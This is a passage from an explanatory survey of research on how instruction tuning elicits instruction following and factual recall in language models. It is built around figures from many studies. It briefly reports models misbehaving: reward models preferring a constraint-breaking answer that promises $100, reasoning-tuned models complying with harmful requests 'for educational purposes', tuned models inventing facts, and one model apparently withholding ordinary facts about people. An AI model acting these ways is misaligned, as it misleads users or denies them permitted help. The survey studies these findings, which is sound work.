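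The models tuned only on responses still followed instructions. Hewitt and colleagues compared them with copies tuned on the complete LIMA examples, using AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. The response-only Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons and the response-only OLMo won 43.7%, where 50% would mean parity. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have revealed the connection between instruction and response, but removing the restatements barely changed OLMo's result.

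Their explanation is that a base model can already match responses to instructions. They took an instruction $x$, its proper response $y$ and a response $y'$ to some other instruction, and checked how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x).$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base Llama and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The probability of a whole response tends to fall with its length, so some of the failures may have occurred because the correct response was long and the wrong one was short.

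Although the base model ranks responses this well, it doesn't answer because it gives other kinds of text a higher probability than any response. Suppose that, after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to another request, "Give me a recipe for cake", one in a billion to a particular tiramisu recipe and one in a trillion to a particular biography. If response-only training makes both responses ten million times likelier, the recipe rises to one in 100 and the biography to one in 100,000. The recipe is now likelier than the request for cake, although the training never paired recipes with requests for them.

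An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer base models and human judges. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the responses alone from each of three datasets. The judges rejected 95% of the untuned model's answers. They rated between 79% and 91% of the response-tuned model's answers excellent, depending on the dataset, compared with 91% to 97% after ordinary instruction tuning. When GPT-4 compared the two tuned versions, it picked the response-only one about 40% of the time, close to Hewitt and colleagues' figure. The instruction-tuned versions often won because their format suited the request better.

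An and colleagues also mixed polite refusals into the responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on the requests and refusals together.

### One task at a time

LIMA's responses are varied, and Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs that variety to follow instructions in general. They fine-tuned a model on a single narrow task and compared it with the LIMA-tuned model on general instructions.

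| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 2 7B, wins | OLMo 7B, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code for short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems for given titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes for named dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games for given player ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on four of the five tasks produced a model that answered general questions. When asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on poems wrote an explanatory paragraph. The chess model instead wrote out a chess game, as it did for almost every instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the response very easy to learn.

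The other models kept traces of their training. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The maths model ended most of its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the maths dataset does to mark a final result. Its whole answer followed the dataset's style only when the instruction resembled a maths problem. For other instructions, its answers matched neither the base model's nor those in the training data.

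To find out how small a change is enough, Hewitt and colleagues dispensed with training and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give each token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and the score adjusts the base model's probability:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}.$$

The first rule gradually raises the score of the token that ends the response, from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens. The second changes the scores of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts, for example to make the model less likely to repeat formatting marks. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the response, which cuts its probability by almost four fifths before rescaling. With all three rules, the base Llama won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after tuning on maths. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Hewitt doubts that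 single-task tuning teaches a model these particular rules, but the result shows that a simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions.

These results rule out the strictest version of the sceptics' claim, that a model needs tuning examples resembling the request. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the answers. A win rate of 24% is far below parity, and the judge compared responses without checking every fact. In one of the answers about state names that Hewitt and colleagues print, the model falsely derives "Kentucky" from a Colonel James Kent.

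The base models' pretraining data may also have included instructions with answers. Hewitt and colleagues chose the early OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included any. It behaved much like Llama. Since developers now often add such data, current base models probably need even less tuning to follow instructions.

### What a reward model learns to prefer

A model can do well on unfamiliar instructions without having learned to follow instructions as such. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for such cases in reward models, the networks that score responses in RLHF. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA to pick the better of two responses to one kind of instruction, then tested them on another kind. They did this for 69 pairings of training and test instructions, which they call distribution shifts.

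Their main measure comes close to the question of how much training elicits. If $S$ is the accuracy on the new kind of instruction, and $T$ the accuracy the same model reaches when tuned on that kind directly, then

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}.$$

If a model scores 72% where direct tuning would get it to 90%, its elicitation is 72/90, or 80%. But guessing between two responses gives 50% accuracy, so even a useless reward model has an elicitation of at least 50%.

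Some of the shifts between training and test were large. A 30-billion-parameter reward model tuned only on Python problems reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history. One tuned on normal Python reached 96% on a version of the language with altered syntax. But tuning accounts for only part of these results. Choosing the response to which the base model assigned a higher probability already worked well on many of these tests, and tuning added an average of 7% of what the model was capable of.

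Clymer and colleagues designed other shifts to separate following instructions from behaviour that usually accompanies it. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn \$100. A reward model tuned on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions tended to score the answer in capitals higher. Reward models also favoured correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for wrong ones, and favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions. TruthfulQA was among the 15 shifts that Clymer and colleagues kept as a benchmark because ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly to them.

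They conclude that the reward models favour personas resembling internet text, such as a person who would take the \$100. The errors fit this conclusion. Across the tests, the tuned model picked the response that was likelier under the base model 70% of the time and the right response 66% of the time, so it was slightly better at predicting which text was likelier than at the task it was supposed to have learned.

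The reward models may not have learned to rely on likelihood itself. If they had, they should have relied on it more after training on data where the likelier response was usually the right one, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind ($r = 0.2$). They also suggest that fine-tuning more readily picks up traits that are common in pretraining text, such as sounding agreeable, but their evidence is weak.

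Clymer and colleagues point out that the results may not apply to models that write answers. The numbers are also from 2023, so they would be a poor estimate of how often a current reward model makes these mistakes. The more lasting problem behind them is that in ordinary tuning data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the one a helpful and knowledgeable person would write, so the model can't learn from the data which of the two to aim for. Larger LLaMA models did better on subjects far from their tuning data, but no better on tests where those two responses differ.

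### Copying from the tuning data

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models copied features of their tuning data into their answers, even when this made the answers less accurate. For example, LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and Llama 2 models tuned on them tended to write that way whatever the question. When a model lacked the facts to fill a long answer, it made some up.

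To test whether the style of the LIMA responses caused errors, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten them and tuned a model on the shortened versions. Its answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. Both models started from the same base model with the same knowledge, so the model tuned on the original responses made some of its errors because of the kind of answer it had learned to give.

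Models also copied content from their tuning examples. A model tuned on Dolly, a set of 15,000 handwritten examples, was asked what causes the northern lights. It described good places to see them, because a tuning example had done so. In another case, a model answered a question about the largest and shortest English words with phrases from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

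Four experts traced invented phrases back to the tuning data. When training had changed all the weights, they linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases to a tuning example on a similar concept. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, they linked 13.9% of 500. I trust the contrast more than the 87%, because tracing a phrase to its source is a matter of judgement and many ordinary phrases will turn up somewhere among 15,000 examples by chance.

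Ghosh and colleagues did not study RLHF or DPO, and Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 2 7B outperformed all the versions they trained. So their results apply to SFT on the public datasets of the time, and we can't assume that a carefully post-trained model makes up facts in the same way.

These findings are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues. Tuning data seems to influence a model most on requests that resemble it. A model tuned on poems falls back on a general way of answering when asked about state names, while a model asked about the northern lights may reproduce a tuning example on the same subject, even though that example answered a different question.

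### Unfamiliar tasks for newer models

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give an extreme example of this using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 moves. In training, the prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models solved 98% and 92% of ordinary puzzles, but when the prompt used other names for the moves, such as the numbers 1 to 4, neither model solved any.

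The models could still play. Lin, Sang and colleagues built a version of the test that showed the new names but accepted only the old ones, and the models succeeded on it 93% and 90% of the time. They were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Early in training, most of their answers had still used the new names, so fine-tuning had reduced their initial ability to follow instructions. Training with varied names restored the success rate to between 84% and 92%, but did not help with larger puzzles.

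Other narrow training carries over much better. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned recent base models only on maths, using about 20,000 problems. Each solution included a long stretch of thinking, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The table compares Qwen3 14B's results after this training with its results after tuning on another maths dataset with lower-quality solutions.

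| Qwen3 14B | Base model | Checked maths solutions with thinking | Lower-quality maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 38.4% |
| Obeying explicit rules (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 52.8% |
| Recognising made-up content (HaluEval) | 54.7% | 72.8% | 62.7% |

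This experiment repeated the single-task one with a stronger model and better data, and this time accuracy improved on other subjects too. When the thinking was removed from the same solutions, the gains on science and programming mostly disappeared, but the IFEval score rose further, to 71.7%. Reasoning and instruction following evidently carried over to different degrees.

The results also depended on the length of training and the base model. The IFEval score fell below its starting point after one pass through the data and recovered only with further passes. Ren and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found poor transfer because they stopped training too soon. In InternLM2.5 20B, the same training doubled the science score but lowered the IFEval score from 51.1% to 46.9%. Training with long thinking also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after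 justifying this in their thinking with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

Transfer between two tasks can help in one direction and hurt in the other. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from the same collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned models 751 times on different combinations, always testing on a type left out of training. For Qwen3 32B, including definitions in the training data in place of an average task raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Adding those questions to the training data lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

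The choice of training tasks mattered far more than their number. Training on all seven other types raised accuracy on the questions that combine facts only from 20% to 22%, but dropping three of the seven raised it to 34%. The most harmful task asked for criticism of a study's methods. Siboni and Rostami used a similarity score to judge whether an open answer was close enough in meaning to a reference answer to count as correct, so some of these changes could reflect how the model phrased its answers.

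Training on several related tasks does not guarantee transfer to another. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned a model on all but one of a set of altered arithmetic rules, then tested it on the remaining rule. Performance fell by 25.5% for one held-out rule and rose by only 0.4% for another. Even a model tuned on all the rules largely failed on new problems that used them, so the model seems to have learned the examples rather than the rules.

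### Unfamiliar constraints

Users often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a required format. IFEval tests 25 kinds of condition that a short program can check, and by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The small open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

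Pyatkin and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models overfit to the old conditions. But they also chose the new conditions to be hard, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. One condition, for example, requires two statements for every question, which would be difficult even for a model trained on it.

Their training experiments separate the two better. They used RLVR, with a reward for each condition met. In some runs, they changed only the numbers between training and testing, for instance from limits of 20 to 40 sentences to limits of 1 to 20. These runs consistently scored lower than runs trained on the test range, although the condition was otherwise the same. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, or better.

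Other runs left a whole category of conditions out of training. Omitting the rules about upper and lower case barely affected the IFEval score, but omitting those about length or keywords lowered it noticeably, so some conditions evidently need their own training examples.

Training on a larger variety of conditions raised the Tülu model's IFBench score to 45.9%. It also made the model favour the condition over the task. In one version of the experiment, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A model asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice may avoid repetition but give a worse recipe.

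Later models may well score higher on IFBench, but a high score will mean less as developers train on similar conditions, which happened with IFEval. *LIFT* (2026) extends the tests to conditions on what a response must contain and conditions that apply to only part of it.

### Other languages

Instruction following carries over easily to other languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises two 2024 studies of models that had learned mostly from English. In one, adding two or three languages to the tuning data was enough to make a model respond in the user's language. In the other, 40 non-English examples made a large difference. In both, tuning benefited from what the model had already learned about those languages in pretraining.

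In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models 220 times on either maths problems or calls to software tools, with the same examples translated into different languages. Tuning on English alone usually improved performance in the other languages too, but it was rarely the best choice. Adding the test language to the training data raised median accuracy by 8.4 points in maths and 9.3 points in tool calls, while adding a different language raised it by 1.6 and 3.4 points.

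Models trained on six or more languages did about as well in widely used languages whether or not the training included examples in those languages. For less widely used languages that differ greatly from the others, including examples still helped. Part of the gain from adding languages may come from more training, because each added language brought another full set of examples, though these were translations of the same ones.

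*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found the same kind of transfer in a more specialised setting, where tuning a Qwen model on English examples improved its handling of hate speech in other languages. The language of the instructions can also matter. In *MaXIFE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly doubled its score on Kyrgyz tasks when the instructions were in English, while for French and Italian it made little difference. The model could therefore do more in Kyrgyz than it did when instructed in Kyrgyz. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, though, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

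### Answering and answering correctly

Instruction-tuned models respond to almost any request, including kinds they weren't tuned on, and this is true of newer models as well as those from 2023. Their accuracy, truthfulness and compliance with unfamiliar conditions improve only sometimes. In experiments by An and colleagues, tuning Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca raised its share of acceptable answers from almost none to almost all, but lowered its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, from 63.4% to 59.8%.

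*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests how well models keep track of objects in a story, using both direct questions and an implicit measure. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on the direct questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve their scores on the implicit measure, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already keep track of the objects, and tuning mainly taught them to answer questions about them.

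Whether a model gives a fact it has learned can depend on how the request is worded. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) taught two copies of a small model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, always as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously seen other capitals only as statements, and the other had seen them in five forms, including questions and commands. Both could complete more than 99% of the new statements. When given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy named the right capital in 0% of cases and the second in 97.7%.

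The earlier training worked even when its facts were wrong or of a different kind. Training on currencies gave 90.0% on the list entries, and training on capitals with deliberately wrong answers gave 63.9%. So practice with requests for some facts can make others accessible, as one would hope from instruction tuning. But it did not make them accessible through every wording. After "X's capital is", even the copy trained on five forms was right only 16.5% of the time.

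Jang and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The training data of a large model covers much of the web and includes far more ways of asking for a capital, so such complete failures are unlikely for common questions. But a test with only one wording per fact would have suggested that their first copy knew nearly all the capitals or none of them, depending on the wording.

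## How many stored facts do post-trained models fail to recall?

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it. An ordinary test score counts both cases as the same error. To separate them, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 post-trained models on WikiProfile, a benchmark that checks each fact in ten ways.

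### Ten tests for each fact

The 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One article, for example, says that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten tests check whether a model has stored this fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. In the other, the same text ends in a question, because a post-trained model may not continue an article in the expected way.

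The model then answers four questions without seeing the article. Two are direct questions about who the bassist was, one worded much like the article and the other in everyday language. The other two are reverse questions about which band he formed, worded in the same two styles. The last four tests are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and another model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ were right and $i_q$ were wrong, the question's grade is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$. Write $E_f$ for the two tests that include the article and $Q_f$ for the four open questions that don't. Then a model

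$$\text{encodes } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{knows } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f.$$

Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding with thinking switched off, so that a model could not work out the answer in its thinking. They tested knowledge with and without thinking.

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model has encoded this fact if it can complete a passage about it. Two questions, each asked in two wordings, then test recall: "Where did Oasis play their first show?" and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model that has encoded the fact recalls it directly if it answers all four versions correctly without thinking, and recalls it with thinking if it needs thinking to get all four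 right. If it misses any of the four even with thinking, it fails to recall the fact.

A model that can't complete the passage usually can't answer the questions either, and this counts as an encoding failure. Occasionally it works out the answers by thinking, perhaps from the stored facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there. Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding.

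| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, these failures fell to 11% and 12%, still far more than the share of facts they had not encoded.

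The high encoding figures apply to facts near the top of Wikipedia articles, and pretraining data almost always include Wikipedia. So the figures don't mean that a model stores 98% of what is on the web.

The figures for the four Gemma 3 models suggest that larger models both store more facts and recall a larger share of the facts they store. The model with 1 billion weights directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these models that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the largest model because it has many more stored facts that it can fail to recall.

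### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure and 84.6% of the popular ones, so a gap of 5 points in storage became one of 21 points in recall. The other leading models showed the same pattern. Earlier research had mostly explained errors on rare facts by a lack of storage, which still seems right for small models. (Page views are only a rough guide to how often, and in how many forms, a fact appears in the pretraining data.)

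Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts, and both reverse questions for 74%. Other researchers had found this asymmetry, called the reversal curse, in models that learn "A is B" but then can't say what B is. The asymmetry disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

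That inference goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question about which band Bobby Paterson formed lists Love and Money among its options. A model that has stored only the link from the band to its bassist can check which option leads to Paterson. The open question gives it no band to start from. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the weights contain enough information to pick out the answer, but a link in one direction could be enough.

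Calderon and colleagues detected no difference in success rates between questions with article-like wording and questions with everyday wording. They compared the two wordings on four pairs of question types for each model, with and without thinking, and none of the 104 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, that a post-trained model recalls a fact only when the question has a familiar wording.

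Wording may still matter despite these comparisons. Both versions were clear, complete questions, unlike the bare list entry that one of Jang and colleagues' small models failed on. The comparisons also measured only overall success rates, and two wordings can have the same rate while eliciting somewhat different facts.

### Does the benchmark exaggerate the gap?

The definition of knowledge is stricter than the definition of encoding, since knowledge requires success on all four of its tests and encoding requires success on only one of two. If a model has a 93% chance of passing each of the four knowledge questions, independently of the others, it knows only $0.93^4$, or 75%, of the facts. If its chance of passing is 80% on every test, with or without the article, it encodes 96% of the facts but knows only 41%, even though it is equally good at both kinds of test.

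Real results are not independent, since a model that gets one question about a fact right will probably get the next one right too. Even so, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts by the four-question rule but only 17% when we count just the direct questions, so requiring success in both directions accounts for about half of these failures. Calderon and colleagues use the strict rule because they hold that knowledge of a fact should not depend on how someone asks about it. But a user who asks one direct question will get the right answer more often than the share of "known" facts suggests.

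The cut-off of 0.5 matters less. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised it to 0.99, and at every cut-off they tried, more than 10% of facts needed thinking. Faulty questions probably inflate the number of failures a little. Calderon and colleagues checked 50 facts that three of the four leading models got wrong and found errors in three of the 50.

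More seriously, the article may help a model guess. A passage that mentions Manchester and the early 1990s leaves only a few likely clubs for a first gig. If Gemini 3 Pro picks the right one from such clues, the benchmark counts the fact as stored, though the model may not have stored it. If the model then misses the question without the passage, the benchmark counts a recall failure. This could make the recall gap look wider than it is, especially for obscure facts.

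The benchmark has some protection against this from an automated filter meant to reject completions that a reader could guess, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline has its base in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so fluency alone is evidently not enough to guess most answers from the passages. But a large model can infer more from a clue, and the filter can't rule that out.

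In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller hint and checked for guessing more directly. They asked 16 open models trivia questions and supplied the first token of the correct answer, excluding single-token answers. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them, 40% to 50%, in all but the three weakest models.

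A first token can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. They gave the model the correct start and, separately, the start of the answer to another question. Both came from the same kind of answer, such as a place or a person, and the model had given them similar probabilities. If the hint worked only by narrowing the choice, the model should be equally confident after either start. In four models, it was more confident after the correct one for 60% to 67% of questions.

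The models therefore held some relevant knowledge that they had not used, but the effect on these questions is modest. A model would reach 65% if it recognised the correct start for 30% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Much of the hint's benefit in these cases could still come from the information it contains.

A separate result makes it more plausible that the errors as a whole involve stored facts. When Llama 3.1 8B thought step by step without a hint, at least one of 16 samples was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Lucky guesses also count as correct under pass@16, so even the 77% is not a count of stored facts.

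### Does post-training cause recall failures?

All the models evaluated on WikiProfile were post-trained, so the benchmark measures how many stored facts models fail to recall after post-training. Calderon and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so we can't tell whether post-training narrowed or widened the gap between what the models store and what they recall. The benchmark could also miss some stored facts, because a post-trained model may fail to complete a passage that its base model would have completed.

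Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In one test, they asked for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5%. They prompted the base models with a few finished examples, such as the area of Lake Victoria, followed by an unfinished sentence about another place. They sampled 8 to 12 answers for each of several wordings and reported each model's results with its best wording.

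| | Base: most frequent answer right | Tuned: most frequent answer right | Base: any answer right | Tuned: any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

The tuned models received these questions through their chat interface. Giving them the base model's prompt instead did not close the gap, and Gemma 3 27B scored 58% with that prompt. So the loss came from the changed weights, not just the prompt.

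Khalil and Mourad describe the facts as forgotten, but a dozen samples can't distinguish a forgotten fact from one that the tuned model produces once in a hundred attempts. Areas were also an extreme case. On the whole task, which included stock exchange listings, national borders and places of death, the tuned weights lowered the scores of both Gemma 3 models by 8.5 points out of 100 and Mistral Nemo's by 1.6 points, but did not lower Gemma 2's. Four pairs are too few to show how common such losses are, but they evidently depend on the particular tuning.

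*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a case in which fine-tuning seems to have damaged recall more than storage. SFT lowered a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, but barely changed its score on multiple-choice versions. When the researchers fed the model the correct answers and checked its probabilities, the first token of the answer was the model's most probable token nearly as often as before SFT. The 43.8% counts only answers that match the expected string, so some of the drop may be due to changes in how the model phrased its answers.

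### How thinking recovers a simple fact

In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly. Of the facts they had neither encoded nor known, they got at most 20% right after thinking. Thinking helps with maths because the model can solve a problem in steps, but it is less obvious why it helps a model recall where Oasis played their first gig, which involves no steps.

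Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. But the difference may arise partly because the model may already answer three of the four questions about an encoded fact correctly and need only one more, while it probably fails all four about a fact it hasn't encoded.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The gap may have narrowed because the model used its thinking to list candidate answers and then checked each one by recalling the fact in the direction it had learned.

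The benefit of thinking seems to depend on training. Models trained to think also became more consistent, giving the right answer in more of their eight attempts. When Calderon and colleagues only prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so in nearly all attempts, which looks more like wider guessing than better recall.

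*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigates why thinking helps models recall facts. It tested three models whose thinking can be switched on or off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, on two sets of 1,000 questions, almost all of them simple factual ones. Thinking raised pass@k for every model, even with 100 samples per question, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Thinking therefore did more than promote answers that were already fairly likely. The few questions that required several steps did not benefit more than the others.

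One cause was extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text before the answer allows more computation, whatever its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

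Filler seems to provide much of the benefit of thinking when the model gives a single answer. In another comparison, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its ordinary thinking. Ordinary thinking had a clearer advantage over filler in pass@k with many samples, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

That content often consists of related facts, which seem to prime the model for the answer. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. A list of the first nine kings was enough for the model to name the tenth.

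Across the questions, these short lists recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and meaningless text of similar length did worse. The Nepal example also shows that recall can be hard to distinguish from inference, since the model may have continued a list it had learned in order.

Priming is risky because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the same model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

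Harder questions lead to more invented facts and more wrong answers, so these totals overstate the effect. Among answers to the same question, the gap appears smaller, but it still favoured thinking without errors. Keeping only thinking that contained facts, all of them true, would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. A user can't get this gain from the model alone, because finding out which thinking to keep requires a search engine.

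Current models may also think in ways that are poorly suited to recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that models did 6.9% worse on average when forced to leave their thinking empty. But adding an instruction to think step by step improved on the models' default thinking by 0.8%, which suggests that training on maths and code had not taught them the best way to recall facts. Training them on factual questions might help.

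### Asking for everything a model knows

All these experiments depend on someone choosing the questions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked 20 models to list every fact they knew about a subject. Their main comparison used 500 of the benchmark's 10,000 subjects. They checked the lists against facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages per subject, measuring what share of the listed facts these sources supported and what share of the sources' facts each list covered.

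Gemini 3 Flash covered more of the reference facts than any other model, at 34.9%, and the sources supported 64.0% of what it listed. GPT-5.4 covered 26.4%, with 84.4% of what it listed supported, and the small GPT-5 Nano covered 8.9%, with 92.8% supported. For most models, omissions were a bigger problem than false statements.

These figures are not comparable with the 95% and 98% for encoding in WikiProfile, because Giordano and Razniewski did not test whether a model had stored the facts it left out. The prompt also suggested only 5 to 10 facts for less popular subjects, while the average subject had 110 reference facts, some of them trivial or off-topic, so a knowledgeable person would have left out many too. In a separate experiment, asking for longer lists raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 20.7% to 27.4% before it levelled off.

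The variation between settings and versions is better evidence of unused knowledge than the totals are. At its low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 subjects and covered 17.2% of the reference facts. At its high setting, it returned only 15 empty lists and covered 30.6%, though support for its statements fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The weights were the same, so the model must have been able to state many more facts than it did at the low setting. The setting made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

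Scores also rose and fell across successive GPT models. On a measure that combines coverage and support, GPT-5 scored 0.165, GPT-5.1 0.417, GPT-5.2 0.234 and GPT-5.5 0.443, with most of the movement coming from coverage. The models are unlikely to have gained, lost and regained this much knowledge within a few releases. It's more likely that how readily they list facts changed, probably because of post-training.

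GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, such as events or animals. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it withhold facts about individuals. If so, some of these omissions are not failures of recall. But the model also returned claims about 22 of 100 invented subjects, for which it should have returned an empty list.

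## Do a model's internal states hold knowledge that its answers lack?

Every test so far has judged a model by the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns to text. A model might also hold facts that no wording of the question, hint or amount of thinking brings out. Researchers look for such facts in the numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

### How a probe works

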